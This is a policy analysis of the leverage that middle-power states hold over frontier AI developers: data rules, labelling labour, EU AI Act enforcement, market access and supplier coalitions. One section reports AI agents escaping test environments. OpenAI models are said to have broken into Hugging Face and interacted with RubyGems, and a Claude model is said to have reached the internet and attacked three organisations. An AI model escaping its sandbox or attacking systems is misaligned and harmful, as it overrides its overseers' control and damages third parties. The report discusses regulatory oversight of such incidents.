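European regulators obtained similar changes, mostly without fines. In June 2024, Ireland's data protection authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta began the training in May 2025 with better notices, an easier way to object and more safeguards. The Irish authority also took X to court in August 2024, and X agreed to permanently stop using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes these results as proof that regulators can change companies' behaviour without a final penalty.

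Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Within weeks OpenAI added a privacy notice, age checks and a way for users to keep their data out of training. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, and under European privacy law the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads such cases. The day after the ruling, the Garante had not seen the court's reasoning and could not say whether it would appeal.

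The Garante acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found that DeepSeek had not clarified how it handled personal data and had a privacy policy only in English. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek had removed its app from Italian app stores, but that people who had already downloaded it could keep using it and the website still worked. The ban was still in force in March 2026. AGCM, Italy's competition authority, describes the web chat as accessible from Italy, and DeepSeek later promised AGCM that it would warn users better about false answers, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. Cross-Border Data Forum's view that DeepSeek is effectively excluded from Italy therefore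 seems too strong.

Meta, X and OpenAI all wanted to keep serving the users whose data was in dispute, so some of the pressure on them probably came from those users' value as customers. DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free and had no office in Europe, and it conceded much less to the Garante. None of these regulators asked the American or Chinese government for anything. The cases show that a state can set conditions on how companies use its residents' data, but not that it can trade that data for access to frontier models.

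### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed charging AI developers for data instead of withholding it. *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (Shukla, 2025) reports that developers would have a legal right to train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, but developers would have to pay them royalties. Developers would owe nothing until they made money from the model, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025). A new collective body would distribute the payments. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and wanted developers to be able to use works for free unless the owner opted out, according to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*.

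Such a licence abandons the third premise by design, because India can't threaten to cut off a developer if every developer has a right to the data. India could earn money for its publishers this way, and it could collect from foreign companies mainly because they want to do business in India.

The proposal has stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but still had not written it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). A court decision has also weakened the case for charging. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge provisionally found OpenAI's training lawful under an existing copyright exception. Other facts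 could still lead to a different result.

The judge also thought that an injunction would hurt India's own model developers and the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them for free. The fourth premise therefore failed in court. A rule against training on Indian articles would restrict a Bangalore start-up at least as much as OpenAI, which has more money for licences and can more easily train elsewhere. In late October the Indian government published a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy (Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026)), so for now it seems more interested in sharing data than in withholding it.

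### Labelling work in Kenya, India and the Philippines

Workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines have labelled images and text for AI companies for years. In 2021 and 2022, Kenyans working for the contractor Sama labelled descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter. Time magazine reported that they took home less than $2 an hour. Nasscom estimated that about 70,000 Indians worked in data labelling around 2020, and that American customers supplied about 60 percent of the revenue. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines did tasks for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI.

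These figures cannot be used to calculate the three countries' share of the world's labelling, because many workers are freelancers and much of the work runs through several layers of contractors. Cen and colleagues also warn that public documents leave out private deals. The three countries probably do a large part of the simple work, but a smaller part of the expert work that developers now spend heavily on. Mercor, which recruits specialists, said in late 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average, and many of them live in the United States.

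Simple labelling is easy to move to another country. In March 2024 Remotasks stopped offering work in Kenya, with little warning, and continued operating elsewhere. Customers can also switch data companies quickly. After Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved away from it, apparently without serious trouble for their models. If a state withheld this work, the leading state's loss (L in the earlier inequality) would come from a few weeks' delay, while the workers would lose their income at once.

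None of the three governments is publicly known to have used labelling as a bargaining tool against a leading state. Content moderators in Kenya had sued Meta over their working conditions, and in 2024 President William Ruto backed a change in the law to protect foreign companies from such lawsuits. He wanted to attract more outsourcing jobs, and a government competing for those jobs is in a poor position to threaten to withhold its workers' labour.

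Specialist work that requires rare knowledge, such as fluency in a small language, might give a country a little more leverage. But to use that leverage, its government would have to stop people from working online for foreign clients, which is far harder than stopping a container of memory chips.

### Industrial data

Manufacturers have data that few outsiders have seen, such as vibration readings, records of failed parts and the movements of robots on an assembly line. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls physical and industrial AI the most realistic opening for states that don't lead in AI. American companies are less dominant there than in general-purpose models, and other countries can't easily reproduce the data from Japanese factories.

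The report's main example is Noetra, a Japanese project with investment from 44 companies and organisations, which is developing models for robots and other machines. Competing manufacturers could improve a shared model without showing one another their data, through a method called federated training. A coordinator sends the current model to each plant, the plant trains its copy on local data, and it returns only the changed parameters. The coordinator then averages them, giving more weight to plants with more data:

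new parameter = Σ (nₖ / N) × parameter from plant k

Here nₖ is the number of examples at plant k and N is the total. If one plant has 3,000 examples and returns 0.8 for some parameter, and another has 1,000 and returns 0.4, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The plants repeat this many times.

Federated training also makes exclusion easier, because an unwelcome developer never receives a copy of the raw data. A plant can leave before the next round, although the model keeps what it has learned. The returned parameters can reveal something about the data, so the companies still need to trust the coordinator or add further protections.

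The premise that the data is irreplaceable is weaker. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 2 million in operation, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, so Chinese developers can probably collect most of the data they need at home. American developers may have more use for Japanese data, which would give Japan more leverage over the United States than over China. But American developers can also get data from American factories or simulations.

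Private ownership is also a problem. Toyota or Siemens may prefer to sell its data, or to exchange it for a good service from an American company. Brookings warns that as foreign platforms move into factories, data will accumulate in those platforms' systems. If a government waits too long, the developers it hoped to bargain with could already have the country's best data.

Noetra also plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could retaliate against the project that is supposed to make the data valuable. Brookings says Japan's strengths in data and robotics create leverage but do not make it independent in compute. It favors Japan competing where customers care who operates a system, such as in hospitals, power grids and railways, and does not recommend using supply chain positions as threats.

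A good test of the Brookings view would be to have a model trained on several companies' machine data predict breakdowns in a factory that none of them owns. If the view is right, this model should clearly beat a frontier model, and keep its lead after the frontier developer has spent a year or two on simulations and whatever factory data it can buy. That result would show that the data is valuable and hard to replace. Showing leverage would also require a leading developer or its government to grant something it had previously refused, such as guaranteed use of its best models, in return for access to the data.

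Noetra expects its first broad model around fiscal year 2028 and its robotics model around 2030. Before then, an early sign will be whether rival manufacturers connect their most valuable machines to the shared model or contribute only data they would not mind losing.

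## Access to national markets and the power to regulate

The regulators who won changes from Meta and OpenAI over training data controlled access to customers those companies wanted. More states can use market access than any other form of leverage, because a government doesn't need a rare machine or mineral to set conditions on what companies sell within its borders. But market access mostly gives states leverage over companies. To use it to change a US or Chinese government decision, a state would have to rely on the companies to lobby for the change.

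### How one market's rules spread

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules shape products sold elsewhere. A company has to meet EU rules to sell in Europe. If a separate European version costs more than applying those rules everywhere, the company applies them everywhere, so the rules spread without other governments' agreement.

Bradford gives five conditions for this:

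1. The market is large.
2. The regulator is able to enforce its rules.
3. The rules are strict, since a company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others too.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
5. The company can't cheaply divide its product between markets.

Suppose a developer earns a yearly profit V in a jurisdiction and would pay c to meet its rules there. A separate version would cost a further d, while applying the rules worldwide would cost g in lost profit elsewhere. The developer's choices are worth

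separate version: V − c − d

one version everywhere: V − c − g

leaving: 0

Suppose, using invented figures, that V is $3 billion, c is $0.5 billion, d is $1 billion and g is $0.2 billion. The developer earns $2.3 billion by offering one version everywhere and $1.5 billion by building a separate version, so it applies the rules everywhere. If the rules made the model refuse work that customers elsewhere pay for, g might be $2 billion, and the developer would build a separate version. In a smaller market, where V is only $0.6 billion, both options lose money at the original costs, so the developer leaves.

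EU policymakers expected the Union's market size and early start to spread the AI Act's influence abroad, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, finds that the Act is too procedural and open-ended to fit Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect well. He thinks its influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which regulators set broad aims and revise the rules as they learn.

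### Can developers divide a foundation model by market?

The fifth condition is the most disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) presents the two main positions. Christoph argues that companies can limit compliance to one market more easily under AI rules than they could under privacy rules. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's privacy law, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full paperwork. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so customising it for each market would cost too much.

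Both views may be right, but about different duties. If a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the result holds in every country. A filter that screens requests is separate from the model, and the developer can switch it on for European accounts only. Testing requirements should therefore spread more easily than restrictions on what users may do.

### What a developer would lose

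Most users of the large American chatbots live outside the United States. In September 2025, Anthropic said that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from other countries. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months ending that September. In early 2026, it said it had 100 million weekly users in India.

User numbers are a poor guide to revenue because many users pay nothing. Meta, which also develops models, earned about 16 percent of its 2024 revenue from users in the EU and a few neighbouring countries. A model developer with $50 billion in annual revenue and a similar EU share would lose about $8 billion a year by leaving the EU market. The developer would also give up later growth there and leave its European customers to competitors.

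India has more people than the EU but probably brings AI developers far less revenue. OpenAI introduced a cheap Indian subscription in 2025 at 399 rupees a month, around $4.50, and later gave it away for a year. If one in twenty of OpenAI's 100 million weekly users in India paid that price, it would earn $270 million a year. Switzerland has only 9 million people, but if one in ten paid $20 a month, they would bring in $216 million a year. These sums leave out business customers, who would raise the Swiss figure in particular. India's bargaining power therefore seems to come mainly from the customers a developer hopes to have later.

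| | EU | India | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 450 million | over 1.4 billion | 9 million |
| Binding provisions on general-purpose AI (Schwab and colleagues) | 26 | 1 or more, all in one instrument | none |
| Whom they bind | Developers, among others | Online platforms | – |
| Likely cost to a developer of leaving | Large | Small now, possibly large later | Small |

India's binding rules, from February 2026, remove a platform's legal immunity if it fails to act on certain AI-generated material, but they don't apply to the model's developer. Switzerland relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act beyond the EU, according to an expert who reviewed the survey's Swiss findings. This is a sensible choice for a small state. If the EU's rules change the model everywhere, Switzerland benefits without risking the developer's departure, though it has no vote on the rules.

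### The EU's powers since August 2026

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which are roughly the same as foundation models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of such models have to test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

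The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

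That is less than a fifth of the $8 billion a year it might lose by leaving Europe, so restricting the model is the stronger threat. But restriction would also take the model away from European businesses and hospitals. The EU's own loss (S in the earlier inequality) would therefore be high, and a developer may doubt that the Commission would do it. The Commission can believably threaten a fine, because a fine would do Europeans almost no harm unless Washington retaliates.

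The EU only partly meets Bradford's second condition, the ability to enforce. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office also buys expertise from outside organisations such as METR, an American organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Even so, the EU is well ahead of other non-leading states. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

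### Agents that escaped their tests

The first enforcement cases will probably concern AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

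OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, cited in Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The Commission has asked leading developers, among other things, whether models run in environments the models can't break out of. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said it was still assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

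The Act may not cover these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this excludes both escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market.

The Commission holds that a developer's duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. The Act offers some support for this view, since Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as the trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in. The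 Commission's more promising argument is probably the one that people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg, that the escapes reveal a failure of risk assessment. A court would still have to decide whether the exemption overrides the duty to assess risks.

A failure to report is a simpler breach and may be easier to prove. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

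### Models that never reach the market

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Regulators cannot withdraw such a model from the European market because it was never placed on that market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may still cover some of these models. The Act's preamble treats a model as marketed once the developer builds it into a product it sells, except when the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether a model that helps design the next commercial model is "essential" to it.

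The gap matters more as developers use their best models for their own research. A company could delay a model's release and still benefit from it for months, during which the threat of losing European customers would have little force. A fine would still hurt, because the Commission calculates it from the company's total turnover, but the Commission would first have to learn that the model exists. Soares also reports a related weakness raised by Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin. A company facing a market restriction can say it has shut the model down and now uses another.

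### Products that arrive late or not at all

Developers can also do without the market for a while. Several AI products reached the EU months after the United States:

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
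| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months |

European rules explain some of these delays. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information, and Apple blamed an EU competition law for its delay. But Britain also had to wait for Sora, so EU law can't fully explain every delay.

These companies all entered the market eventually, which suggests that it was worth the cost of compliance. But from September 2024, the licence for Meta's Llama models barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that work with images. Meta cited the unpredictability of European regulation. It gave the models away, so it lost little direct revenue by excluding Europeans. Market access is therefore weaker leverage over open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese models.

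A delay also puts pressure on the regulator, because local companies that want the product will complain to their own government. This pressure grows with the length of the delay and the size of the frontier premium.

### American pressure and European delay

The US government treats many foreign digital rules as trade barriers. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. India had abolished its tax on online advertising that April while it sought a trade deal. In August Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that keep such taxes or rules. States that want to build data centres have particular reason to fear the export limits.

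The EU has yielded less to US pressure. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and X €120 million that December, under competition and platform laws. The US Trade Representative responded to such measures by naming European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including SAP, Spotify and the model developer Mistral. These cases suggest that a large market can withstand pressure that makes a smaller one give way. However, these disputes were not about frontier models, which Washington may care about more.

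The EU has also weakened or postponed some of its own AI rules, partly because European companies complained about the burden. The code of practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025, two months late. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, also removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on everyone. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the most detailed safety rules for models bind only the companies that signed the code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

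The simplification didn't favour developers in every respect. The Omnibus requires some of them to report incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities, and it keeps August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

The same survey examines how far other non-leading states have tried to regulate these models. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, its five researchers, from the training and research organisation Arcadia Impact and The Future Society, searched nineteen states and the EU for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They coded each provision separately, using the original legal texts, and recorded an absence only after completing a search. An AI model proposed most of the coding, which a researcher then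 checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

They found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions, of which 85, or 22 percent, are legally binding. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding rules of their own in force. Seven of these (Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa) have no binding rules at all, and two (France and Germany) are bound by EU law. The tenth appears to be the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions apply in a financial free zone in Dubai.

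Very few binding rules apply to the companies that build models. The survey's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but a later section counts South Korea's 2025 framework act as requiring this. Even if the act counts, its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so even a binding rule may give a government very little leverage.

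In one count, 90 prohibitions target a use of AI, 24 target a capability and 13 target an outcome. A regulator can check a model for a banned capability before its release, but it usually can't enforce a ban on a use until someone misuses the model.

The survey contrasts these findings with a critique by Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow who proposed trading data centres for model access. Leicht argues that the EU's Act has faltered and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also thinks the EU's earlier technology rules spread abroad when they attracted little political attention, and that AI now attracts more. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he urges safety advocates to give up "the unrealistic pursuit of leverage and global governance" and work on how their countries deploy AI.

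Schwab and colleagues reply that these states have mostly done so already, since their rules fall largely on hospitals, banks, platforms and public agencies. This supports Leicht's description of what is practical, but it doesn't show that stricter rules would fail, because only the EU and South Korea have put binding, economy-wide duties on the companies that build models. The survey also measures legal texts rather than their effects, and its categories come partly from the EU's Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete.

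Leicht himself acknowledges in *The Awareness Gap* that market access may give states some leverage. He notes that if much of the world passed rules that slowed the spread of AI, investors would probably be less ambitious, although the leading states would still have their home markets. Many large markets would have to act at once. The rules would also harm the countries that passed them, so this is more a last resort than a way to obtain better testing.

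### Conditions on buying and importing AI

As a customer, a government can refuse to buy an AI system without passing a law that binds the seller. Japan has no binding AI rules of the kind the survey looked for, but its June 2026 purchasing guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to complete detailed checks. Officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat a ministry's guidance as something they must obey.

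The guideline covers only what the Japanese government buys, and developers can make a separate product for government use, as OpenAI and Anthropic have for American agencies. Conditions that require evidence are again the most likely to have a wider effect, because a safety test of the underlying model is useful to every buyer. If several governments asked for the same test, a developer could run it once for all of them.

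According to the survey, Leicht distinguishes such conditions, which apply equally to every supplier, from those that favour domestic companies. He considers the second kind a first step towards protectionism, and the survey's sample contains no example of it. In his proposal for importing AI, Leicht warns that governments may force their offices and businesses to use inferior models to keep a national champion in business. He mocks the French state's video-call software, which he says officials abandon for the telephone. The joke is unfair to Mistral, whose models work, but having to use a much weaker model would hamper a ministry's daily work.

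His proposal would replace scattered subscriptions with long-term national agreements. A government would negotiate directly for its own access and also set guarantees and conditions for contracts between local businesses and foreign developers. He matches the terms to three levels of risk:

| Risk | What the supplier does | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Raises prices or offers a weaker model | Software that can switch between developers |
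| Rationing | Gives scarce computing power to other customers | Several suppliers in different places, and some domestic compute |
| Cutoff | Ends access altogether | Secure domestic systems for vital work, and a weaker allied model as a fallback |

The table is useful because a remedy for one risk may do nothing for another. Competition between two American developers can limit price rises, but a single order from the US government could stop both from supplying a country. Buying enough domestic capacity to survive a complete cutoff would be an expensive way to deal with a price rise.

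Leicht's conditions are meant to secure supply, and a government could add safety terms, such as access for its own testers before release. But each added demand uses up some of the government's bargaining power, and the developer may ask for lighter regulation in return. A long import agreement also makes the country more dependent on the model it covers, so regulators would find it harder to threaten to remove that model from the market.

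## Coalitions of non-leading states

When one country withholds an input, a leading state can look for another supplier or retaliate until that country gives way. Both responses would be harder if several suppliers refused together. No group of non-leading states has publicly tried this with the AI supply chain, though several writers have proposed it and some governments have begun to cooperate more loosely.

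### What pooling adds

The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold most of the supply chain steps that neither leading state could replace within a few years, from EUV machines and their mirrors to photoresist, high-bandwidth memory and leading-edge fabrication. Some of the best substitutes for one country's product come from another country in the group. Chip designers that lost access to Taiwan's TSMC would probably turn first to South Korea's Samsung. Micron, the American alternative for memory, makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan.

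A coalition could also hurt a leading state both in the short term and for years if, between them, its members could withhold memory and photoresist as well as lithography machines.

The harm from separate threats doesn't simply add up, though. Once a shortage of memory chips has stopped production, withholding photoresist as well does little extra damage. The coalition gains more by closing off substitutes and spreading retaliation over more countries.

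### Why a member might leave

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five countries threaten to withhold their inputs unless a leading state guarantees them access to its models. The guarantee is worth $20 billion to each country. Carrying out the threat would cost each one $4 billion in lost sales. The leading state can afford to inflict $70 billion of retaliation in total, because retaliation hurts its own economy too, and it divides this equally among the countries taking part. In billions of dollars,

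cost to each member = 4 + 70 / number of members

The threat is believable with five members, because each would lose $18 billion, which is less than the guarantee is worth. If there are only four, each would lose $21.5 billion, and it is no longer believable.

The leading state therefore needs to win over only one country. It offers that country the same guarantee plus $3 billion of data centre investment. The country gets $23 billion by accepting, compared with at most $20 billion by staying in the coalition. The other four get nothing, and the leading state has given one guarantee instead of five. Every member can foresee this, so each has a reason to take such an offer before another does.

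A deposit could help keep members from leaving a coalition. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), an essay on a joint allied AI project, suggests that members commit most of their resources in a form they can't take back. If leaving meant losing a $6 billion deposit, a country would gain only $17 billion by leaving. But staying is worth $20 billion only if nobody else leaves first, so a member should stay only if it puts the chance of another member leaving first below 15 percent. With a $15 billion deposit, that limit rises to 60 percent. Small deposits therefore work only among countries that already trust one another.

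The costs would also fall unevenly. If Taiwan's lost sales were $10 billion, it would lose $24 billion by taking part and would refuse. The other four could each pay it $1.5 billion, which would cut its loss to $18 billion but raise theirs to $19.5 billion, leaving them almost nothing to gain.

Money can't remove potential members' dependence on the United States for defence. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on it for protection against nearby threats, and Germany and the Netherlands rely on it through NATO. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join a coalition that Washington opposed. Without the East Asian members, a coalition would lose the inputs that would have the fastest effect if withheld.

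### Four strategies for one country

A government that doubts its partners may prefer a strategy it can follow alone. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a Chatham House paper (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), sets out four strategies, and only one of them, "share", requires a coalition.

| Strategy | What the country does | Best argument | Main objection |
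|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Makes itself hard to replace in one or two steps | A small state can gain worldwide influence | Nobody knows which steps will matter in the 2030s |
| Align | Commits to one leading state's technology | Fast access to the best systems at lower cost | The leading state's priorities may change |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining with others | A leading state can't easily isolate one member | Members need trust and a way to enforce promises |
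| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries | The country can switch if one supplier fails | It is complex, and may make every supplier's government suspicious |

Chatham House advises governments that want to specialise to audit their strengths, invest in one or two of them and block foreign takeovers of strategic companies. Its cautionary example is DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million. Even keeping such a company may not be enough, since the monopoly held by the Dutch company ASML has attracted American pressure.

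According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates had leverage when it aligned with a leading state, and used its capital and energy to win concessions. But alignment works only as long as the leading state remains willing and able to provide access. Hedging avoids relying on one state's continued access, and open-weight models make hedging cheaper. But it requires skilled officials, because a government can gradually become locked in as its data formats and staff training adapt to one supplier. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, adds that the leading states may eventually leave others little room to choose.

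A country can follow several of these strategies at once, but each affects a coalition differently. Specialised members give the coalition something to withhold. Aligned members have the most to lose from a joint threat, and hedging members want to keep good relations with everyone.

### Swing states

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about staying uncommitted. Tran uses the term "technological swing states" for countries with enough technology to matter and enough freedom to deal with both leading states. These countries have influence partly because nobody can fully check an AI model from the inside. Buyers and governments therefore rely on audits and certificates, which a country that both sides trust can supply.

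Tran studies Singapore, India and South Korea. Singapore cooperates with the United States, China and the EU on separate tasks, and offers testing and governance frameworks that companies can use across borders. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to move discussions of AI towards development and inclusion. South Korea delayed choosing between the United States and China. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and after the 2022 American export controls it obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American tools.

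The Korean waivers are the most concrete of the three gains, but they also show the strategy's weakness, because Washington could withdraw them and in 2025 partly did. Tran calls South Korea's position fragile and does not claim to show that ambiguity caused these outcomes. The United States may have granted the waivers mainly because it needed Korean memory. Ambiguity also conflicts with collective action, because a swing state that both sides value for being uncommitted is an unreliable partner in a joint refusal.

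### Building capacity together

Brookings wants non-leading states to build shared capacity, chiefly in industrial AI, and to promise to buy from one another. It favours this over withholding supplies. Its best argument is the size of these states' public spending. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, while the EU's July 2026 tender for up to seven large AI data centres offers at most €10 billion of public money. If those authorities committed 1 percent of their purchases to shared AI projects, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year and borrow against it.

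Brookings also proposes rules to discourage members from leaving. Countries would get access to shared computing power and models only while they kept contributing, and the main decisions would require a supermajority, so no single member could block them. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies but could not hand over shared assets. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital, firm orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American providers.

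The main objection is that the effort would be hard to fund. Brookings estimates that it would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. Purchasing commitments could fill part of the gap, but World Trade Organization rules limit how far governments can favour particular countries' suppliers. Brookings expects the US government to object, possibly by imposing licence conditions on advanced chips or tariffs on semiconductors.

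### An allied frontier model

Leicht's proposal in *The Moonshot* is much more ambitious. A group of democracies would found a company to build a frontier model, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Governments would pay most of that and own the result.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
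| Staff, including researchers hired from American developers | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting and taking over computing power before the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his chip figures could be far off but is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. His argument assumes that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that allies can't rely on the United States to share them. If both are true, only a frontier model of their own would protect the allies. He thinks a developer that stays a few months behind would be little help, because it couldn't copy models that Washington kept secret. If Washington did share its models, allies could buy those instead.

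This leaves out the cases in between. In a partial or temporary cutoff like the one in June 2026, a model a few months behind the frontier would be quite useful.

The project would also need American chips, which Washington could refuse to export. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in which members would respond to a chip ban by withholding EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. Nvidia depends on these inputs, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for chip exports to continue. Members would be asking Washington only to keep allowing those exports. But Leicht's likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia, which could withhold lithography machines but not most of the world's advanced memory. The shield would therefore act slowly, while a chip ban could halt construction within months.

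Leicht himself concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". Governments would have to stake their finances on a speculative project that Washington could disrupt through trade or defence. He told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion, so by his estimate the price is already close to $600 billion. Canada committed $2.3 billion to its national AI strategy that month (Stan, 2026, *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*), less than half a percent of Leicht's original estimate.

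guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, proposes that the same countries first pool their chokepoints and bargain for access to American models. This would cost far less, and if it failed, they could use the same alliance to build a model. Both plans could collapse in the same way, with Washington making separate deals with members. That is a good reason to try the cheaper one first. But a failed attempt wouldn't be free, because it would invite retaliation and show Washington which members were easiest to win over.

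### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

The United States has already brought many of these countries into a coalition of its own. It launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals, and by September 2026 the declaration had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the EU, which joined only after initial opposition from France. Of the five supplier states discussed above, all but Taiwan are known signatories.

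Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that the framework of the same name gives members access to shared investment opportunities and encourages joint projects and coordinated export controls. None of this is legally binding. A supplier coalition would need much the same coordination between licensing offices, but in Pax Silica that coordination serves a US-led strategy.

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it a year earlier, he offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. The offer may attract governments that want training, technical help and a say in international rules, though they can use Chinese open-weight models without joining.

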